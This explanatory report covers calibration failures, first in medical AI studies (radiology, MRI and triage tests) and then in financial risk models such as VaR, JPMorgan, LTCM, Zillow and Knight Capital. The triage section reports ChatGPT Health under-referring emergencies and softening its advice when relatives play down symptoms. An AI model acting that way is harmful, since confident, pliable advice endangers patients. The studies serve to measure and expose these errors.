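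The simplest way to measure a chatbot's confidence is to ask it to answer a question and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Researchers do this, and patients can too. But the model produces the rating the same way it produces the rest of its text, by predicting likely words, so the rating may not match how often the model is right.

Another way to measure confidence is to read the probabilities that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) before writing it. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "A" is a natural measure of confidence in option A. In free text, a diagnosis with a high total probability may look uncertain because that probability is divided between two names for it, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Long reasoning can make even a wrong final answer look almost certain, because the answer fits the reasoning before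 it. Outsiders can read token probabilities only if they have the model itself or its developer provides them.

The remaining way is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. This works with any chatbot, but 20 answers cost about 20 times as much as one. When each answer is a single letter, agreement depends closely on token probability, because the model picks each letter at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely letter. At a temperature of 0.7, a letter with a token probability of 80% would come up about 88% of the time if the only alternative had a probability of 20%.

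Agreement between repeated answers shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A model that has learned a false claim may repeat it 20 times out of 20. Its stated confidence might still be only 60% if its developer trained it to sound cautious about medicine.

### Risky answers that models repeat

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured confidence by agreement in their paper *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. In March and April 2026 they tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, which has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. A radiologist had marked a third of all the answer options as ones that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them. A smaller group of options also carried an "unsafe" label because they directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation.

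The study counts an answer as "dangerous overconfidence" if it is wrong, has either of these labels and has a confidence of at least 0.80. The formula for confidence is

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a}{\ln(K+1)}$$

Here p is the share of the repeated answers that were option a, and K is the number of options. The extra 1 allows for unusable answers. The result is 1 if every answer agrees and 0 if the answers are spread evenly. Most models answered each question 20 times. On a four-option question, 19 matching answers out of 20 give a confidence of 0.88, and 18 give just under 0.80 at best. A cut-off of 0.80 therefore requires at least 19 matching answers, and 0.95 requires all 20.

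The table gives averages over the 34 models, with the cut-off at 0.80.

| Material supplied with the question | Accuracy | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 8.0% |
| Short explanation by a radiologist ("clean evidence") | 94.1% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages retrieved from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 5.7% |
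| Report compiled by an automated search of Radiopaedia | 78.1% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take in | 74.0% | 6.0% |

With the cut-off at 0.95, the rate was 7.5% without reference material, 1.4% with clean evidence and 7.6% with the search report. These rates are almost the same as at 0.80, so in most of the dangerous cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Using each model's most common answer, which was tested on eight of the models, therefore made little difference. Without reference material, it raised their accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and cut high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%.

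The radiologist wrote the clean evidence knowing the right answer, so it represents a best case. A hospital can't supply such a text for a case it hasn't diagnosed yet. Still, the improvement suggests that many of the errors came from missing or misapplied knowledge, which better reference material could partly correct.

In the search condition that Wind and colleagues call "agentic", a separate program searched Radiopaedia for the models being tested. It wrote one report per question, and every model received the same report. Compared with simple retrieval, this raised accuracy by two points but also raised dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. The shared reports are a likely reason, because one report can correct or mislead many models at once. On one brain-imaging question, 29% of the models chose a high-risk wrong answer without reference material, and 91% did so with the report.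 On another question, the report cut that share from 62% to zero.

Even without shared reference material, the models tended to fail on the same questions. Fifteen of the 200 questions, including one that all 34 models got wrong, accounted for about 46% of the high-risk errors in that condition. A second opinion from another model is therefore weaker protection than it seems. In four groups of three models, all three chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions.

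Agreement within a single model was also a poor guide to errors. When models answered without reference material, average confidence was 95% on correct answers and 88% on high-risk errors. Withholding every answer with confidence below 80% would have removed only about a third of the high-risk errors.

These rates may not apply elsewhere. The panel includes very small and old models but no commercial chatbots. Without reference material, the rate of dangerous overconfidence was 9.0% for Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and 3.0% for the larger and newer Qwen-3-32B. The rates also depend on who judges the risk. A second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels and marked more options as risky, so the rates would probably have been higher with the second radiologist's labels.

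### Brain scans: high confidence in almost everything

Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, asked six models that can read images to state their confidence as a number. The test used 4,032 images from the brain scans of 250 people, plus 70 photographs of other things and images of random noise. The models had to identify the type of scan and the direction of the slice, and decide whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and on which side it lay. A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

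| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong | Confident errors, share of all answers | Share of wrong answers that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 96.8% | 33.0% | 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 94.9% | 42.8% | 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 91.7% | 42.6% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 81.9% | 36.0% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 92.2% | 46.2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 84.4% | 35.7% | 73% |

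The last column is calculated from the rounded figures in the others. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when wrong, because it was confident about nearly everything. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 30.7 points, so its average confidence was at most about 98% when right, compared with 97% when wrong. A user could learn almost nothing from that difference. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives at most 85% when right and 82% when wrong, so it was less confident than Gemma in its errors mostly because it was less confident in general.

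The audit does not establish why Gemma-4-12B stated such high confidence. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note that it feeds image data directly into the language network, while the other models use a separate image encoder. They add that differences in stated confidence partly reflect how developers trained each model to express certainty. Training can make stated confidence more reliable on medical image questions, so a model can be accurate without stating high confidence in its errors.

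Gemma-4-12B also had the lowest rate of confident errors, because it made fewer errors. It would be the best model for someone who had to accept every answer. But it flagged almost no answers as doubtful, so it would be little help to someone who planned to check only those.

MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, detected tumours somewhat better than the original but was slightly more confident when wrong. It scored 0.58 on tumour detection, where guessing would score 0.50.

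The 33% to 46% range is not a rate of misdiagnosis, because several of the questions have little to do with diagnosis. All six models scored close to chance when asked which side a tumour was on. The models are also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and were given only one slice of the scan with each question. The figures can't be compared directly with the 8.0% from RadSaFE-200, because a stated confidence of 80% is a different measure from 0.80 on the agreement scale, and the MRI audit counts all confident errors, whether or not they could cause harm.

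### What a failure rate of over 80% counts

Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work (*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026). Each case revealed information in stages, with questions moving from possible diagnoses and tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. Failure rates were highest for the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, where they often exceeded 80%.

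The failure rate is the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. The questions asked for every option that applied, and a model failed if it missed one right option or included one wrong one. A model that listed the patient's actual illness and four other reasonable possibilities would still fail if the answer key had a sixth. The failure rate therefore does not show that chatbots "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases", as Business Standard reported.

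Such strict scoring turns small errors into a high failure rate. If a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right only about 20% of the time and fail the other 80%. The models' average accuracy over all the questions in the study ranged from 81% to 90%, so that measure must give credit for partly correct answers.

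The models did best at final diagnoses. Business Standard reports that failure rates were below 40% and that the best models were more than 90% accurate. It also quotes lead author Arya Rao as saying that the models are "great at naming a final diagnosis once the data is complete".

Rao and colleagues interpret the weak early results as a sign that models settle too soon on single answers. That would be overconfidence, but the failure rate can't confirm it, because listing too few conditions and listing too many both count as failures. The study did not measure confidence. It also had no doctors answer the same questions, so it can't show whether the models did worse than doctors would have.

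Newer models generally did better. The study combines accuracy at five stages into one score, the area of a pentagon, so a model with 88% accuracy at every stage would score about 0.77. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64. Models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the rest, even though the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. The tests date from 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

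*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, which tested chatbots on prenatal diagnosis, found a similar contrast in somewhat newer models. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on questions that asked them to match related facts. On questions based on patient cases, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than a chief physician.

### What people do with the answers

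Written tests give the model a complete, orderly description of the patient, but members of the public have to decide what to mention and how to interpret the reply.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised trial in which Oxford researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to imagine facing at home. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group did not. The researchers scored each choice against three doctors' answer.

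The chatbots did well at naming the conditions when researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but the people who used them did no better than the control group. A wrong decision in this trial could therefore have come from the model, from a question that left out a detail, or from a user who ignored good advice. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might ask better follow-up questions, but a higher score on written cases would not be enough to show that they do.

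Trials with medical users have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model alone did better than the doctors with or without it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reported a much larger gain among 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students may have gained more than the doctors because they had less knowledge to set against the model's suggestions, which would also have made them less able to spot a confident mistake.

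### Urgent cases

Triage advice implies a level of confidence even when the chatbot gives no number. If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, advice to wait a day or two makes sense only when the chance of an emergency is below about 1%.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test soon afterwards, in which researchers gave the chatbot 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and collected 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and impending respiratory failure. It correctly recognised textbook emergencies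 such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when friends or family played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The plausible range for the 11.7 figure is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6. In cases involving suicidal thoughts, messages about crisis help appeared more often when users described no specific method than when they described one, although a specific method usually signals greater danger.

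The 52% figure is less precise than 960 responses might suggest, because the responses came from 60 cases, only some of which were emergencies. The researchers also chose cases to stress the system, so the figure does not estimate how often the system fails ordinary users.

A smaller test had better results. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line, missed one, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both chatbots were overcautious about a kidney infection. Five cases are too few to be reassuring, since a chatbot that misses 45% of emergencies would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The five also included well-known emergencies such as stroke, which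 ChatGPT Health handled correctly in the larger test.

### From test errors to injuries

All these errors happened on exam questions, stored scans or invented cases, so none injured a patient. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, points out that an earlier study of ChatGPT-4.0 also did not measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late. In that study, experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of the chatbot's 94 answers to be correct.

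The number of injuries depends on how many people ask a chatbot about a real emergency and follow bad advice to wait, and on how much harm the delay causes. Some people will call an ambulance whatever the chatbot recommends, and others will go to hospital only because a chatbot told them to. Tests on written cases can't show how many people are in either group.

Finding out how often medical chatbots are confident and wrong would require linking their conversations to patients' medical records. The chatbot company has the conversation and the hospital has the outcome, and neither can normally see the other's data.

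## How did trading and pricing models underestimate their own errors?

A bank can see how its predictions turn out, unlike the developer of a medical chatbot. Its risk model estimates how much the bank could lose the next day, and the accounts then show how much it lost. Even so, banks and funds have repeatedly lost far more than their models allowed for.

### Value at risk as a calibration claim

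Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $20 million, it should lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in 100. A common method of calculating VaR applies the price changes from each of the past 500 days to the current portfolio and sorts the results. The fifth-largest loss is roughly the 99% VaR. A quicker method assumes that returns follow a bell curve and multiplies their standard deviation by 2.33.

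VaR is a one-sided prediction interval, so anyone who has the daily results can check its calibration. A year has about 250 trading days, and losses should exceed the 99% VaR on about 2.5 of them. If returns follow a normal distribution and the bank reports half the correct VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 31 days.

Bank supervisors call this check backtesting. The Basel Committee's international standard *Internal models approach* sorts models into three zones by their number of exceptions, or days when the loss exceeded the VaR. More exceptions mean a higher multiplier on the bank's modelled risk, so the bank must hold more capital. The probabilities in the last three columns below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The column headings give its error rates as percentages of VaR, assuming a bell curve.

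| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model | VaR 12% too low | VaR 29% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

A model that reported half the true VaR would almost certainly fall in the red zone. Smaller errors are harder to catch in a single year. A VaR that is 12% too low produces twice as many exceptions as it should, but still has a 44% chance of a green result. The Basel Committee uses an amber zone because it accepts that no single cut-off would catch the inaccurate models without also rejecting many accurate ones.

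The test also doesn't measure the size of losses. Suppose a trading desk earns $1 million on 995 days out of 1,000 and loses $500 million on each of the other five. Its 99% VaR shows no loss, because the desk loses money on only 0.5% of days. It has about a 99% chance of a green result in any year, even though it loses an average of $1.5 million a day. The committee's probabilities also assume that daily results are independent, but large losses tend to cluster.

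Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, calls VaR "a fraud" in The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), but the article also gives an example in VaR's favour. In December 2006, VaR and other indicators at Goldman Sachs suggested that something was slightly wrong, and the bank investigated months before the mortgage market collapsed. This is Goldman's own account, and VaR was only one of several indicators that pointed to a problem. The signal was useful because people responded to it while it was still small.

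### JPMorgan: a lower number made room for a bigger bet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to pay their debts. The positions belonged to its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. People chose the trades, but the bank used a value-at-risk (VaR) model to measure their risk and set limits on how high that measure could go.

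A US Senate subcommittee reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In January 2012, the office's VaR rose enough to push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new model, and its VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions were no safer. No longer constrained by the limit, the traders kept buying, and the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

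The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. In its own report on the loss, the bank partly blamed a formula error that lowered the VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts. The bank reported that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, this formula gives 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error therefore halved the estimated volatility wherever the formula applied. The new model also used a different method from the old one, so the error may not explain the whole fall in the VaR.

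The formula error is a software fault and not overconfidence by the test suggested earlier, because nobody intended the division. But it produced too narrow a range, and the people who relied on that range had reason to be suspicious, because the new model halved the estimated risk of the same positions a few days after they had broken a limit. The office argued that the old model had been too cautious. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

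Backtesting could have exposed the error well before May, but only with honest daily results. The bank's limit used a 95% VaR, which losses should exceed on one day in 20. Over the roughly 70 trading days the new model was in use, that would mean three or four exceptions. If the model's VaR was half what it should have been, and returns followed the bell curve, there should have been about 14, a large enough difference to notice. However, the Senate report found that traders had been valuing their positions at flattering prices to hide losses. The bank later cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million because of those valuations.

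Even an accurate one-day VaR would not have forecast a $6.2 billion loss that built up over months. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The close match with the final loss is partly luck, since the model was estimating an extreme outcome and not the likely one. Between January and April, the portfolio also broke the office's various risk limits more than 330 times. Managers seem to have ignored the uncertainty. This weakens the case that a correct VaR would have stopped the traders, since it would have kept only one more limit in force in an office that was already overriding the others.

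When JPMorgan first disclosed the problem on 10 May, it put the loss since the start of the second quarter at about $2 billion. The quarterly report it filed at the same time described its disclosure controls as effective, according to an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to four American and British regulators. As with Cruise, the penalties for what the company had reported added to the cost of the original error.

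### Long-Term Capital Management: correlations from calm years

A portfolio's risk depends on the risk of each position and on how the positions move together. Modellers have to estimate those correlations from past data, but positions that look unrelated in calm years can fall together in a crisis.

Suppose a fund has ten positions, each with a daily standard deviation of $10 million. In calm markets the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, and the fund's 99% VaR is $101 million. The table shows how often its losses would exceed that figure if conditions changed but the fund kept using the same model.

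| Conditions | Standard deviation of the whole portfolio | Days with a loss above $101 million |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: correlation 0.1 | $44 million | 1% |
| Correlation rises to 0.8 | $91 million | 13% |
| Correlation rises to 0.8 and each position's volatility doubles | $181 million | 29% |

In the second row, the fund's losses exceed its VaR 13 times as often only because it has lost the benefit of diversification. Each position on its own is no riskier than before.

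Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics. In many of its trades, it bought one asset, such as an older government bond, sold a similar but slightly more expensive one, such as a newer bond, and waited for the price gap to close. It spread these trades over many countries and markets, and in ordinary years their results were largely unrelated. When Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August 1998, investors around the world sold anything that seemed risky or hard to sell and bought the safest assets, so the gaps widened in all of those markets at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* draws the lesson that a supposedly safe position can turn out to be highly risky in a market crisis.

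Each gap was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the profits worthwhile. It had about $4.8 billion of its own capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, and well over $100 billion of assets. With $25 of assets for every dollar of capital, a 4% fall in the value of the assets wipes out all the capital.

A leveraged fund can be forced to sell assets well before it loses all its capital. If a fund with $125 billion of assets and $5 billion of capital loses 2% of its assets, or $2.5 billion, half its capital is gone and its ratio of assets to capital rises from 25 to 49. To bring the ratio back to 25, the fund has to sell $60 billion of assets while other holders of the same assets are also trying to sell. Its sales push prices down further, which causes more losses. A model that assumes the fund's own trades don't affect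 prices leaves out these losses, and the resulting error grows with the size of the fund.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) named excessive leverage as the main policy issue, because it makes one firm's problems more likely to spread to others. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that weak credit controls at banks and brokers had allowed the fund to grow too large and borrow too much. Its lenders trusted its models and reputation, or at least didn't insist on knowing how much it had borrowed in total.

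James Leach, who chaired a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the case, said that keeping the fund solvent had required an extraordinary intervention by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 14 banks. The banks put in about $3.6 billion and took over nearly all of the fund.

The effects of the model's errors and the borrowing are hard to separate. Without leverage, the same wrong correlations would have meant a poor year, but the partners would probably have borrowed less if the correlations had been accurate. As with the Kelly stake, overconfidence caused the damage by making the bet too large.

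### What a 25-standard-deviation day is evidence of

By August 2007, Goldman Sachs's flagship Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year, according to Dowd and colleagues. The finance chief's remark about 25-standard-deviation moves referred to this fund. Taken literally, the remark means that the bank had a good model and extremely bad luck, but luck that bad is too improbable to be the explanation.

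Suppose a risk manager is 99.9% sure that the model is right and sees a 0.1% chance that the true standard deviation is twice the model's figure. The fund then loses five standard deviations, as measured by the model. The chance of a loss at least that large is one in 3.5 million if the model is right, but about one in 160 if the true standard deviation is double, because the loss is then only 2.5 standard deviations. The loss is therefore about 22,000 times more likely if the model is wrong. Given the manager's initial doubt of one in 1,000, the odds are now about 22 to one against the model, so the manager should be about 96% sure that it is wrong.

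For a loss of 25 standard deviations, the ratio has more than 100 digits, so a manager who had allowed even a one-in-a-billion chance that the model was wrong would have to abandon it. The calculation assumes a bell curve on both sides of the ratio, but using a different curve would already mean replacing the bank's model. Dowd and colleagues argue that bad luck usually goes with incompetence, so investors need not decide which of the two to blame.

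The episode was short and did not look like a general crash. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* notes that some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven funds in history reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%, and that the episode ended as suddenly as it began. The paper infers from indirect evidence that one or more large funds had to sell quickly. Because other funds used similar methods and held similar shares, the selling hit all of them together. Past prices gave little warning because the danger came from how many funds had come to own the same shares.

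Goldman's next finance chief made a similar remark in early 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped capping the value of the franc. He said Goldman had experienced a "20-plus standard deviation" event, according to the economist John Kay, who replied that such things do not happen. For more than three years the central bank had stopped the franc from rising past a fixed rate against the euro, so recent data showed very small movements near that rate. A standard deviation calculated from those years measures how well the cap was holding and does not measure how far the franc could move if the central bank removed it.

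### Zillow Offers: software that bought houses

A trading firm can usually sell a share within seconds, but selling a house takes much longer. From 2018, the American property website Zillow used automated pricing to buy and resell houses through its Zillow Offers business. When an owner asked for a price, software estimated the house's value and Zillow made a cash offer. If the owner accepted, Zillow repaired the house and put it back on the market. In 2021, it began using its published automated estimate as the opening offer for some houses.

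Zillow's profit on each house depended on forecasting what it would sell for three to six months later. In its November 2021 shareholder letter, Zillow admitted that it had been unable to do this, and that its errors in both directions had been much larger than it had modeled as possible. It had gained an average of 5.76% per house in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 house, that is a gain of about $23,000 followed by a loss of $20,000 to $28,000 half a year later.

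On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had already contracted to buy at prices it now knew were too high. That would bring the total to about $544 million to $569 million.

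Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow did not publish its software's forecast ranges, so outsiders cannot calculate how much too narrow they were. The company's second-quarter gain is also evidence of forecast error. Prices rose faster than the software had predicted, which made Zillow money and may have made the error look like skill.

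### Why the accepted offers were the bad ones

A buyer in Zillow's position can lose money even if its estimates are right on average. Homeowners know about problems such as a damp cellar or noisy neighbours, and can compare the offer with an estate agent's estimate. They are therefore most likely to accept offers that are too high, a problem economists call adverse selection.

In an invented example, 300 houses are each worth $400,000. The software offers $380,000 for 100 of them, $400,000 for another 100 and $420,000 for the last 100.

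| Offer | Offers made | Share accepted | Houses bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| $420,000 | 100 | 60% | 60 |

The average offer is $400,000, which is correct, but the average price paid is $410,000, so the company overpays by $10,000 a house. If the errors were twice as large, the lowest offer would be $360,000 and the highest $440,000. If owners then accepted 2% of the lowest offers and 90% of the highest, the company would overpay by about $29,000 a house. Doubling the errors nearly triples the loss per house because owners are also more likely to accept offers that are further above the correct price.

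A developer who tested this software on all 300 houses would find no bias, because the bias appears only among the 100 houses that the company bought. Similarly, the betting formula in the horse-racing test selected the races in which a language model's estimates were too optimistic. A careful buyer would measure its errors on accepted offers and bid lower to allow for them. It would then buy fewer houses, which is a problem for a company trying to grow.

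Adverse selection was present in every quarter, so it cannot by itself explain a swing from a gain to a loss. It probably worsened, though, as the market cooled in the second half of 2021. Software that still forecast rapid growth would have made generous offers to owners who could see that buyers were becoming scarcer.

### What Zillow's managers added

Management decisions turned a forecasting error into a loss of this size. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter, up from 3,805 in the second, and sold only 3,032, so its holdings were growing just as its forecasts were about to be least accurate. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that managers who had fallen behind their purchase targets had raised offers above the level that the software and its analysts suggested. If so, some of the overpayment was deliberate.

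The company also lacked the workers to repair and resell houses as fast as it bought them. Zillow Group blamed these limits for pushing sales into the fourth quarter. The later a house sells, the harder its sale price generally is to forecast.

Zillow's housing division was losing money for other reasons too. It lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, and about $118 million of that was not part of the write-down. It lost $76 million in the same quarter a year earlier, when it was selling far fewer houses. Opendoor, the largest rival, stayed in the market after Zillow left, which suggests Zillow's own forecasts and choices mattered. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when house prices began to fall, so the risk was not limited to Zillow's software.

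### Choosing the winner from past data

Home sellers selected Zillow's mistakes by accepting offers that were too high. A trading firm can make a similar error on its own by testing thousands of strategies on past prices in an afternoon and keeping the best. The chosen strategy's test results will include any luck that helped it rank first.

Suppose every strategy on the list is worthless, with a true average return of zero and a standard deviation of 10% a year. The table gives the average annual return that the best one can be expected to show on past data.

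| Strategies tried | Best result over one year | Best result over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% a year |
| 10 | 15% | 7% a year |
| 100 | 25% | 11% a year |
| 1,000 | 32% | 14% a year |

The expected return next year is zero in every row. A single worthless strategy would earn 25% or more in only about one year in 165, so the result looks like strong evidence to someone who knows of only one test. But with 100 strategies, the chance that at least one does that well is about 45%. This is called backtest overfitting. Correcting for it requires knowing how many strategies were tried, which often isn't recorded. Real strategies tend to resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller than the table suggests. Longer histories also reduce the effect, but slowly.

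A more realistic list has some good strategies on it. Suppose the strategies' true expected returns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3%, and a year's luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 10%. The best of 100 strategies would show a return of about 26% on past data, but its true expected return would be about 2%. Choosing it is sensible, since it is probably better than average. But a trader who believed the 26% and used it to set the stake by Kelly's formula would bet about 12 times too much and lose money in the long run.

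There is good evidence that trading programs overfit past data in practice. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the past and later performance of 888 programs that users had written on Quantopian, an online trading platform. The usual measure of risk-adjusted return, calculated on past data, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. The more often a user had tested a program on past data, the further its later performance tended to differ from its tested performance. Overfitting would produce this pattern, though most of the users were not professional fund managers.

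Published research has a milder form of the problem. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff followed 97 company characteristics that earlier papers had linked to higher or lower share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of each paper's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting, and they attribute the further fall to investors who read the papers and traded on them. That trading changed the market, so an estimate that was accurate at first could be too high for anyone who used it later.

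## What goes wrong when trading software acts faster than people can check it?

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its software malfunctioned for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The software was sending orders to fill customer requests that it had already filled, so the loss did not come from a bad forecast. By contrast, a fund that mistakes a lucky strategy for a good one usually loses money over months, which leaves people time to notice.

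### Knight Capital: old code on one server

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the router. Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

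In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

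When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counting step, it kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced about 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. (This is the count of completed trades in the SEC's legal order; its press release refers to more than 4 million orders.) Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of other shares that it had sold without owning them.

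The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight probably bought shares at prices its own orders had pushed up, then lost money when it sold them.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the router with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up, but the monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. While the router kept trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

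### Why better probabilities would not have helped Knight

Knight's router lacked any check on its own state, such as a comparison of the orders it sent with the orders it had received. It did not estimate whether a share would rise or how likely an order was to be a mistake, so there was no miscalibrated probability to correct.

Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. This resembles the failure in Uber's test car, where the software discarded signs of uncertainty, except that the information lost at Knight was a known fact. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of every share price would not have stopped the router from sending the same orders.

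An enforced position limit would have stopped Knight's router. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that exceeding it did not block any orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing that limit would have halted the orders within seconds. Even a $100 million limit, loose enough for a busy broker, would have done so in under a minute. With that higher limit, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million, if losses were proportional to position size.

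A limit of this kind works even if nobody knows what has gone wrong, which is useful when the cause is nine-year-old code that everyone has forgotten. Knight had a limit on the prices it would pay, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

Ten months earlier, another Knight desk had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could fail in a similar way. It paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, in the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

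### The Flash Crash: selling by volume alone

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss that afternoon. The official account centred on a selling program that, unlike Knight's router, worked as its user had set it to.

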